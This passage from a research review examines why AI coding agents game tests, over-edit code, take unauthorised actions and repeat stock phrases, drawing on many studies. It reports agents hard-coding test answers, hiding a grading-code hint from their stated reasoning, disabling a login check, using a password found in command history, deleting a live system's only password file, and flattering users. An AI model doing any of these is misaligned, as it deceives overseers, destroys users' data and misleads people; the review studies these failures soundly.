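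We also can't assume that an agent's stated reasoning reveals why it acted. For the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. When the hint was another person's opinion, the model mentioned it in its reasoning 67% of the time on one set of questions and 55% on the other. When the hint was a piece of grading code that revealed the answer, the model never mentioned it. So the labelled hacks that first drew attention may be only the most visible ones.

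Asking models to check their own work for signs of gaming has had mixed results. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had models do this whenever their visible score improved. The share of attempts that raised the visible score without a real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one benchmark but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

Direct instructions have worked better, at least with some models. The table compares cheating rates under weak or no instructions with rates under strong ones.

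| Source and test | Model | Weak or none | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, impossible tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 80% |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| *Reward Hacking*, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
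| Zhong and colleagues, conflicting repair tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

Anthropic's earlier advice to ask for general solutions may not always work, since the first row shows that a similar request made no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these impossible tasks. Anthropic says the newer models respond to the request because they follow instructions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's persistence looks like a stubborn habit, but a model that follows instructions poorly in general would behave the same way.

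One of the successful instructions, the strictest prompt in ImpossibleBench, told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. This wording resembles the if-then plans that can disrupt human habits. But it also made clear what the user wanted, which should change the behaviour of an agent that is exercising a skill.

Some agents also cheated largely because they had no other way to finish the task. In the main experiments, agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns and received feedback on every failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a repair task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting versions fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

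### People do this too

A model could have learned about special-casing tests from the many people in its training text who do it. Students hard-code answers for automatic graders, and programmers with a deadline add an exception for the one test that won't pass. One reader of Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet commented that they did the same thing themselves. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

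Based on these precedents, a programmer under pressure suits the persona account better than a cheat does. Such a programmer first tries to fix the problem, runs out of ideas, then adds the exception and labels it for whoever reads the code next. They might well write that the tests have to pass. This character explains why the exception comes after attempts at a real fix, why it has a comment, and why the agent openly admits that the code is a hack.

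Some evidence doesn't fit the persona account. A programmer under pressure has no reason to add exceptions for tests that already pass, or to replace a fast program with a slower one that needs faked results. Human examples in the pre-training text also can't explain why hacks became so much more common after RL in Thaman's benchmark, since RL doesn't change that text. Defenders of the account can say that RL made this character more likely, but the hacks alone don't show whether its other traits, such as careless checking, also became more common.

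The persona account needs a different character to explain the more inventive hacks, because someone who gives up on a bug late at night usually wouldn't break into the grading system. Plenty of people in computer security would, so the account can explain GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits as well. But if it needs a new character for each kind of hack, we can't use it to predict which kind to expect next.

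## Why do agents edit files and call tools beyond what the task needs?

Hard-coding an expected value makes a failing test pass, but an agent gains nothing by renaming variables in an invoice file or looking up a fact the model already knows. This extra work needs a different explanation, and four are plausible. Training may not have penalized extra work, so whatever extra work the model tended to do persisted. The model may have copied it from example sessions during fine-tuning. The harness's standing instructions and tools may encourage it. Or the Assistant may have the character of an over-diligent colleague who, when fixing one line, also improves the lines around it.

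### Which parts of a patch does the task need?

The procedure that Goel and colleagues use, which undoes one block of a patch at a time and reruns the tests, gives each successful patch a score:

necessity = blocks whose removal makes the tests fail / all blocks

Goel and colleagues applied it to 7,660 successful sessions in which 18 models ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Most came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and 932 came from DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. The main score covers only program code. They report changes to test files separately because the benchmark discards them before grading.

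This procedure can miss unneeded code, as the session with the leap-year bug shows. Undoing the two lines that return 61 makes the test fail again, so the special case counts as needed. The procedure could also miss the renamed variables. If a variable appears in two separate blocks, undoing the new name in only one of them breaks the file, and any test that runs that code will fail. The measured share of unneeded code is meant as an upper bound, but in cases like these it is too low.

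In the average patch, 11% of the code blocks were unneeded on SWE-bench Verified and about 20% on DeepSWE. These averages include many patches with a single code block, which is needed by definition. Across all SWE-bench Verified patches, about a quarter of the code blocks that agents wrote as part of a fix were unneeded.

Much of the apparent bloat in agents' patches comes from edits to tests. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, 61% were to tests and 13% to documentation. The added tests were often useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

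Undoing the unneeded code changed what the program did in 89% of the cases checked. For example, the extra code sometimes raised or suppressed an error on inputs close to the tested ones. So harmless tidying, like the renaming in the illustration, is not typical of the extra code agents leave behind.

It is also uncertain whether agents over-edit more than people. When judged only by the tests, developers' patches on SWE-bench Verified had slightly more unneeded code than agents' patches, 14% compared with 11%. Goel and colleagues then had a model write short programs that called the changed code, and counted a block as needed if its effect matched the behaviour of the developer's patch. By this measure, agents had more unneeded code, 7.5% compared with 3%. But this check favours developers, because any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches their own patch. When every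 change in behaviour counted as needed, agents again had slightly less unneeded code than developers.

### Small bugs with a known fix

Researchers can measure the excess more directly by breaking a working function themselves, since they then know exactly which change would repair it. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this with 400 Python functions of about ten lines each. Half of the bugs needed a change to only one token. They defined the excess as:

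E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken function, G is the original and M is the model's repair. The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. An excess of zero means the model changed no more than it had to.

One of the functions needed only a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks, type conversions and code for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models. Among those that always passed, the median number of lines each model added ranged from 2 to 60.

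In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models for minimal edits and still found large differences in precision, which is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Their main set contains 5,751 programs with up to four single-line bugs each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both fixed about 76% of the programs, but Sonnet's precision was 72% and Codex's was 40%. Without the request for minimal edits, Codex's precision fell below 20% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped by 40 percentage points.

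Models might rewrite whole functions because they remember the published solutions. Chai and colleagues tested this by having a model reword the solutions, then inserting bugs into the reworded versions. If models were reciting the published solutions, their output would match the reworded programs less well and precision should have fallen, but it rose by about three points.

Over-editing also doesn't seem to be a response to difficulty, unlike much special-casing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the excess was largest for errors in list slices such as `x[a:b]`, which models fixed 87% of the time, more often than the other bug types that led to over-editing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small error of this kind makes the surrounding code look unsafe. Of the 530 repairs with the most excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the problem again from scratch instead of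 patching it, and about a quarter added features such as plots or reports.

### When does the excess enter the patch?

Before their main study, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. They replayed each session edit by edit, recorded which step had last changed each block, and had a model label that step's purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks (4%) came from steps where the agent was exploring the code, reproducing the bug or testing a hypothesis. Writing the fix accounted for 83%, and revising it for 11%. No person checked the labels, but a second model usually agreed about which steps were debugging.

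The agent writes most of the excess as part of its solution, so forgetfulness is not the explanation. This suggests that training taught the agent to include more in a fix than the task needs.

Agents also keep most of that excess when asked to justify it. Goel and colleagues showed models their own patches, or in some cases a closely related model's, and asked them to drop every change they could not justify. By the stricter check, the models dropped only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. They were better at spotting changes in behaviour that the developer's patch did not make, so a model can recognise some of the excess it wrote.

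### Does a price on edits reduce them?

Zhu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with RL on broken programs. In the main version, a failed repair scored −0.2 and a successful one scored:

r = 0.1 − E

A successful repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failure. The penalty also changes what the model learns from tasks it always solves. Suppose four attempts all pass, with excesses of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If only correctness counts, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With the penalty, they score 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, which gives advantages of about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so training favours the smallest repair.

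On kinds of bug that the model had not seen in training, RL for correctness alone produced an average excess of 0.189. Adding the edit penalty reduced this to 0.050 and raised the pass rate slightly, from 74% to 78%. Edits were also smaller on real bugs in Java, a language absent from this training, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the pass rate stayed at about 7%. General coding ability did not decline.

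This is good evidence that over-editing persists because nothing penalises it, but weaker evidence about where it came from, since the model already over-edited Java code before this RL began.

Agents could originally have learned to make unneeded edits by imitation. In another condition, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on minimal repairs. On familiar kinds of bug, it matched the size of those repairs almost perfectly, with an excess of 0.002, but on unfamiliar kinds its pass rate fell sharply to 46%. A model can evidently learn the size of its edits from examples, so one trained on sessions full of repairs larger than necessary would presumably learn to do the same, though the experiment did not include such sessions. A fairer test would fine-tune one agent on ordinary sessions and another on the same sessions with the unneeded blocks removed. Goel and colleagues recommend this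 pruning but did not test it.

The harness has little effect on how much unneeded code an agent leaves. On tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved in both Copilot's command-line agent and its coding agent, 91.0% and 90.3% of its code blocks were needed, respectively. Six GPT models showed a similarly small difference between Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The model matters much more. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Limited ability is also a poor explanation, because the models that solved more tasks on DeepSWE tended to leave more unneeded code.

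Users can reduce unnecessary edits by asking for fewer changes, at least on single functions. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. They conclude that models normally act as if the user had asked for robust code. However, Goel and colleagues cite a study of whole projects in which requests for minimal patches barely helped.

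### Actions that nobody authorised

Extra code mostly takes up a reviewer's time, but an unrequested action can destroy something. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the user has not authorised it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one of their scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing temporary files, project notes and an old settings file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. A careful agent would delete the temporary files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

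Qu and colleagues tested how much agents rely on an explicit statement of scope. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, one with a block of text setting out what the user consented to and one without it. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models and counted the scenarios in which the agent overstepped.

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
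| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% therefore comes from another company's model running in Anthropic's software, and from a small, hand-picked set of scenarios. In the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and other features, the effect nearly disappeared. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated boundary and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect as an upper bound.

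They interpret it as a response to a cue. On their account, an agent that sees the statement stops inferring the boundaries and checks its actions against the text instead. But the statement also contains information, and a person who learns what they may delete will make fewer mistakes too. The drop alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent is responding to a cue or has simply understood what it is allowed to do.

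One way to separate them is to change the wording but keep the meaning. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect boundaries while pursuing a goal, set the same limits in a short casual message and in a formal document. When results from all the models were combined, the wording made no significant difference to how often agents broke the rules. This suggests that agents read the limits rather than react to particular words, although it doesn't prove that wording has no effect. A more revealing test would be the reverse, in which researchers keep the format of the consent statement but have it permit the deletion of the old settings file. An agent that reads permissions would then delete the file, while one that just becomes cautious when it sees such a statement would leave it alone.

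Missing permission can't fully explain this behaviour, however, because agents also crossed boundaries that the request had stated explicitly. In one run, the agent OpenHands deleted a file marked "do not delete" and an old database script that the company had to keep.

The harness hardly affected over-editing, but it had a large effect on overstepping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of the main scenarios in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than Claude Code did, so its low rate wasn't simply due to doing less. Qu and colleagues attribute it to OpenHands asking before it continues. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in all four products, so the cause could equally be the default instructions or the tools. The model also matters, because MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in only 11.8% of scenarios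 in Claude Code. These rates are probably a little high, because human reviewers agreed with only 19 of the 25 runs that the automatic judge flagged in a sample of 50.

Many of the overeager actions helped with the task, unlike renaming variables. When a user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass, it rewrote the login check to let everyone through. When a user asked it to deploy a service, it searched the command history for a database password and used what it found. A reward for finishing tasks would directly reinforce such shortcuts if nothing in training penalised them.

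### Searches, repeated checks and retries

Goel and colleagues identified 4,860 sessions in which the agent's own tests passed, and in 62% of them the agent went on editing. They graded almost all of these patches as they stood when the agent's tests first passed, and 97% already passed the benchmark's tests. Among the sessions that still ended in a successful patch, half of the later work affected only tests, documentation or settings. In another 43%, the later edits cancelled out, and only 7% changed the program itself. Most of this work was unnecessary for the score, but edits that cancel out may still have had a purpose, since a careful programmer sometimes breaks code deliberately to check that a test fails.

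Retrying after a failure has a clearer benefit. When Chai and colleagues let models try each repair up to three times, in one version showing them the tests and error messages, the models fixed more programs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code's precision was only about 50%. Chai and colleagues think that models treat an error message as a signal to rewrite more instead of using it to locate the bug.

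As with edits, the remedy would be to subtract a small penalty from the score for each tool call. Suppose a task is easy enough that all eight attempts pass, and four of them include one needless search. With a penalty of 0.01, those four score 0.99 and the others score 1.00. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is only 0.005, so the attempts with a search get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The small penalty therefore has as strong an effect as the difference between passing and failing would on a harder task. If some attempts fail, the penalty has little effect, so it would mainly affect tasks that the model can already do, where needless calls are most common.

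This makes an agent more selective only if it can tell when it needs a tool. Suppose searching raises the pass rate by 30 percentage points on hard questions and 0.2 on easy ones, and each search carries a penalty equivalent to 2 points. An agent that can tell hard questions from easy ones should learn to search only on the hard ones. Otherwise, it has to treat them all the same way. If a tenth of the questions are hard, searching gains 3.2 points on average, which exceeds the penalty, so the agent should search every time. If only a twentieth are hard, the average gain is 1.7 points, so the agent should stop searching and fail questions it could have answered. The prompts in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* had a similar drawback.

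Penalising searches would also help to tell the causes apart. If the agent quickly stops making needless searches but still searches on hard questions, it had probably learned a useful skill under a reward that gave it no reason to search less. If it keeps searching on easy questions even though it can tell they are easy, habit becomes a more likely explanation.

### An over-diligent colleague?

The persona account is most plausible for over-editing. A conscientious engineer might add extra tests, fuller documentation and checks against unlikely inputs. Such engineers are common, and they write a lot of the text that models learn from. A request to leave the original code alone would restrain them, as it restrained the models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

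If over-diligence is a trait, its effects should also occur together. Goel and colleagues' figures offer some support for this. Across the 18 models, those with a larger share of extra edits of any kind, including tests and documentation, tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation, calculated from the published results, is about 0.5, but part of it arises because the broader measure includes the unneeded code.

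The trait explains unrequested actions much less well. Claude Sonnet models were among the more restrained editors in both Chai and colleagues' and Goel and colleagues' experiments, yet Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code was the most overeager of the 15 combinations that Qu and colleagues tested. The experiments used different versions of Sonnet, so the mismatch is only suggestive. The actions themselves are a bigger problem for the trait explanation. An over-diligent colleague might add an unnecessary login check, but would be unlikely to disable one to make a test pass, or delete the only copy of a password file. The reward explanation covers both kinds of behaviour, because disabling the check gets the test to pass and unnecessary input checks aren't penalised.

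The persona account, in which the model plays an over-diligent colleague, also has trouble explaining the effect of the harness. Sonnet 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to overstep in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Defenders of the account can reply that each harness describes a different sort of assistant and the model plays the one described. They would then have to identify the words responsible and show that those words also change how much code the model rewrites, which so far seems to depend very little on the harness.

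The models that Zhu et al. trained to make small edits would allow a more direct test, because the training didn't cover searches or other people's files. If those models now also search less and leave unrelated files alone, the training probably changed a general trait. If they only write smaller patches, the colleague persona explains little that the penalty on edits doesn't already explain.

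## Why do models repeat the same stock words and phrases?

Tests don't check an agent's choice of words, so test scores can't explain why one agent ends with "Perfect!" and another compares a bug to a goblin. Such wording must come from some other reward, the model's training text, or drift. In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it traced one such tic to its source.

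### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The search began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company was not alarmed, and the figures alone gave it no reason to be, since among tens of thousands of words, a few rare ones will double or triple in frequency from one model to the next for no interesting reason.

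GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. Part of the gap could arise because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

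OpenAI then used Codex to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The words themselves may not have earned the reward, since the answers that contained them may have been more playful throughout. Researchers could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun and scoring the same answers again. In either case, training with this reward would make the creature words more frequent.

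OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks that the tic transferred from the Nerdy training and that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs could then reinforce it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

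Such reuse strengthens a phrase by repetition alone, as in Miller and colleagues' account of habit, but the first step still needed a reward.

### Why removing the personality was not enough

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the reasoning version of the model. If Nerdy users had moved to the other settings and asked the same questions, we would expect mentions to drop by about two-thirds.

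The other remedies, withdrawing the reward and filtering the training data, came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having a Nerdy setting. So OpenAI gave Codex an instruction instead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, five other named creatures and animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

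The public found the instruction before OpenAI explained the tic. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, mentions a Reddit post that pointed out the instruction that week. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post of 28 April by Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI published its account the next day, along with a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the model to mention goblins again. Removing the instruction brings the tic back because the instruction only suppresses it and doesn't change the model's parameters.

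### A nerdy character?

The persona account plausibly explains how the goblin references began. The Nerdy prompt described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. The published parts mention no creatures, but such a character might well talk about goblins, and engineers have long blamed gremlins for faults they can't explain. OpenAI jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy" too, which may be partly right, because a coding session could itself suggest a nerdy speaker. If a language model judged which answers sounded nerdy, it may also have associated nerds with a fondness for goblins.

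The spread to ordinary answers is harder to explain this way, but the proportional rise gives a clue. Adding a fixed amount δ to the raw score that a model gives a rare word multiplies the word's probability by about e^δ in every context. Suppose goblins appear in 40 of every 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt and in 0.5 of every 10,000 without it. If training adds 1.1 to the word's score everywhere, the model becomes more likely to write it with or without the prompt, and both rates roughly triple, to 120 and 1.5.

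A persona could produce the same numbers. Suppose only a nerdy character mentions goblins, and the model writes as that character in one ordinary answer out of 80. If the character starts mentioning goblins three times as often, the rate of goblin mentions triples both in ordinary answers and under the Nerdy prompt. But if training had made the model write as the character more often, the rate would have risen in ordinary answers and stayed about the same under the Nerdy prompt, because that prompt already asks for the character. OpenAI saw both rates rise by nearly the same proportion. If this simple picture is right, training changed how the nerdy character, or every character, talks, and did not make the ordinary Assistant much nerdier.

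The model also mentioned raccoons and pigeons, so it had learned more than a single word. It seems to have learned to compare things to small, unglamorous creatures, which is a broader pattern than repeating "goblin" but much narrower than a persona.

OpenAI tracked only creature words, so its published data don't show whether the rest of the Nerdy style spread as well. Researchers could also count other traits suggested by the prompt, such as enthusiasm for philosophy, appeals to the scientific method and jokes at the expense of pretentious people. If these also became more common in ordinary answers, training moved the Assistant towards the Nerdy character, whereas a rise in creature words alone would mean the tic spread without the rest of the character. The November complaints about overfamiliarity may be a sign of a wider change in manner, but OpenAI doesn't connect them with the Nerdy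 reward.

### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people came to associate the word "delve" with machine-written prose. The suspected cause of its overuse is reward from human evaluators. Developers show them two answers, ask which one they prefer, and train the model towards the preferred answers.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of a small Meta model, Llama 3.2-3B, with the Instruct version, which had gone through this kind of training. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, though 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in the whole sample. Juzek and Ward found 814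 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model did. Instruct also used 813 of these significantly more than the human authors did in the original second halves.

Pre-training alone therefore doesn't explain the overuse. The Instruct model also differs from the base model in instruction tuning and safety training, but Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most likely cause.

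To test whether people prefer the overused words, researchers had the Instruct model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They picked 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants in the Global South, where companies often hire evaluators, and discarded careless or hurried responses. Of the remaining 4,039 choices, 52.4% favoured the version with more overused words.

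This result is less secure than it looks. The main test treats every choice as independent, even though the choices all came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same average, but with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 55%. Where the richer version contained "nuanced", only 46.6% of choices favoured it.

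The experiment also left out "delve". Juzek and Ward removed every version containing any of 21 notorious words, because readers had begun to react against them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), their earlier study, tested such words with 201 participants in India, and "delve" seemed to put people off. So there is no direct evidence that evaluators liked the best-known verbal tic. They may have liked it before it became a sign of machine writing, but an experiment run after the backlash can't show that.

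A slight preference can still have a large effect. Llama 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If the training reached its theoretical optimum, the new probability of a text y would be:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

π₀ is the model before training, r(y) is the score implied by the evaluators' choices, and β controls how closely the new model has to stay to the old one. If evaluators prefer one text to another 52.4% of the time, the usual assumption about choices gives a difference in r of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, training multiplies the ratio of the preferred text's probability to the other's by about 2.6.

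The frequency of "underscore" rose 29-fold. For one round of training to produce that increase, evaluators would have to prefer texts with the word about 58% of the time, other things being equal. A weaker preference would be enough over several rounds, each starting from the previous model. So human feedback could have produced the increase, but the measured preference alone doesn't explain it.

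It is also unclear why evaluators might like these words. Almost all the overused words were becoming more common before language models arrived, so young evaluators may have passed on a change already under way in English. Evaluators may also have skimmed unfamiliar texts and taken scholarly words as a sign of quality. Some commentators have suggested the words are common in the evaluators' dialects, but Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not supported this.

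Newer models can learn the words without any such reward, because what began as a tic is now partly common usage. Kobak and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Training on these abstracts exposes a model to the words in articles published under human names.

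### The same phrases in different roles

If a stock phrase belongs to a persona, it should disappear when the model plays a different one. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) searches 145,090 texts from persona simulations for phrases that distinguish one model from another. It compares how often each pair of words occurs in one model's texts and in the other models' texts, adjusting for rare pairs.

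The models had recognisable mannerisms. GLM-4-32B favoured "resonates deeply" and "beautifully captures", Gemma-4-31B favoured "stop trying" and "fancy way", and Magistral-Small favoured "alright listen". The top phrases for gpt-oss-20b included "merkle root", a term from cryptography, so some of the differences reflect subject matter as well as style.

This suggests that some mannerisms stay with the model when its role changes. A defender of the persona account could call this leakage from the Assistant, like the coin toss that Marks and colleagues describe. But then the role the model is playing would be a poor guide to its phrasing, and knowing which model is writing would be more useful.

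### "You're absolutely right"

*absolutelyright.lol* (yoavf, 2025) counts how often Claude Code tells users that they are absolutely right. The counts come from one developer's sessions, so they don't show how common the phrase is in general.

There is good evidence that people reward models for agreeing with them. In a study reviewed by Wu and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people's preference ratings often favoured answers that matched a user's stated view. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the validating assistants more highly, even though the advice made them less willing to repair a conflict. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too validating, a problem that the company's standard evaluations and user preferences had not revealed.

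None of this shows that training rewarded the words "You're absolutely right". An agent can write them and then explain why the user is mistaken, or agree with a false claim without any stock phrase. Wu and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure use of the phrase separately from agreement with false claims.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested whether coding agents go along with a user who insists on something the project's own documentation contradicts, without mentioning the contradiction. Codex did so in all six of its replies, and Claude Code in none of its six. Claude Code thus did well on the substance, even though it is the product known for the phrase. However, six replies are a small sample, and the test did not count the phrase, which later versions may use less often.

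Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good reason, also varies by subject. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A fixed response to being corrected should depend mainly on whether the user has objected, whatever the subject. Counting how often the phrase appears in each subject, and separately after objections, would show whether it follows sycophancy or only the user's objection.

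In one experiment, style and substance did change together. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they endorsed false beliefs more often. The persona account would predict this if the training had made the Assistant into someone anxious not to upset people. A stock phrase of agreement could be part of that character, but it could equally be an empty courtesy that remained after the developer had trained the sycophancy away.

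### Odd words in the reasoning

Reasoning models write working notes before they answer, and these notes have their own tics. Wu and colleagues cite a Chinese forum thread from February 2025 about the recurring openers in DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning. Its participants distinguished the reasoning from the final answers. Tics in the two can have different causes, since an evaluator who reads only the answer can't prefer one style of notes to another.

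If the score depends only on the answer, training does little to keep the notes close to ordinary English, and a strange word can spread by drift. Some openers may also be useful. Writing "wait" makes a correction more likely to follow, so it could help the model catch mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues found such remarks in a base model before RL, and although the remarks became more frequent afterwards, this did not reliably go with higher accuracy. Common usage explains where "wait" came from, but it could have become more frequent through usefulness, drift or both.

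### Counting tics in coding agents

Complaints about repetitive wording in the coding agents of 2026 are easier to find than measurements of it. In the release thread for Grok 4.7 on Cursor's forum, Wu and colleagues found three comments that described long preambles, strained metaphors, repeated explanations and recurring vocabulary. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. That score covers excessive praise, agreement and apology, so it can't show whether any particular phrase has become rarer.

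Xiaomi came closest to measuring a repetitive behaviour in an agent. In September 2026 it reported that its MiMo-V2.6 model sometimes issued identical tool calls within a single response, at rates that depended on the agent software. Three days after launch, the company replaced the Pro version with one that did this less often and kept the same name. Xiaomi measured repeated actions, not stock phrases.

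Wu and colleagues propose two measures that would work for phrases:

I = responses that contain the phrase / all responses

U = responses where the phrase is unwarranted / all responses

Counting how often agents use a stock phrase needs only a text search, while counting how often the phrase is out of place needs a judgement about context. The data for both already exist. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The collection contains 41,622 written responses by agents and 355,942 tool-use turns. If, for example, "Perfect!" appeared in 8,000 of the responses, and 2,000 of those came after a failed test run, agents would have used the phrase in 19% of responses and misused it in about 5%.

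SWE-chat includes the tool calls, so researchers could also check what happened just before the agent wrote "Perfect!". If the word follows passing tests much more often than failing ones, it at least carries information about the test results, but if it follows both equally often, it looks more like an automatic response to a test run ending. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions, so the result would mostly describe one product.

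### Which tics have a traceable reward?

To trace a tic to a reward, a developer should show that the reward favours the wording on the same task, that the wording spreads during training, and that it stops spreading when the reward is removed. OpenAI showed the first two for its models' references to goblins. GPT-5.5 can't be used to test the third, because its training began before the reward was removed. Testing it with later models will also be difficult, because OpenAI filtered the training data as well.

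"Underscore" and similar words are much more common in the Instruct model than in the base model, but the evidence that evaluators favoured them is weak. Researchers have found that training rewards agreeing with people, but they have not found a reward for the particular phrase "You're absolutely right". The idea that "Perfect!" comes from a reward for cheerful closing messages is still a guess.

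Common usage is enough to explain why most of these phrases exist. Long before language models, people wrote about gremlins in machines, described characters in novels taking deep breaths, and congratulated one another on being right. But common usage doesn't explain why a model overuses one familiar phrase out of thousands, or why GLM's is "resonates deeply" while Gemma's is "fancy way". Post-training is the obvious candidate, but differences in the pre-training text could also be responsible, and the phrase counts can't separate the two.

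## Do agents follow the goal or the cue when the two conflict?

Outcome devaluation separates habit from skill in rats by making their food reward disgusting to them. The closest experiments with language-model agents keep the situation the same but remove or change the task.

### Acting without a task

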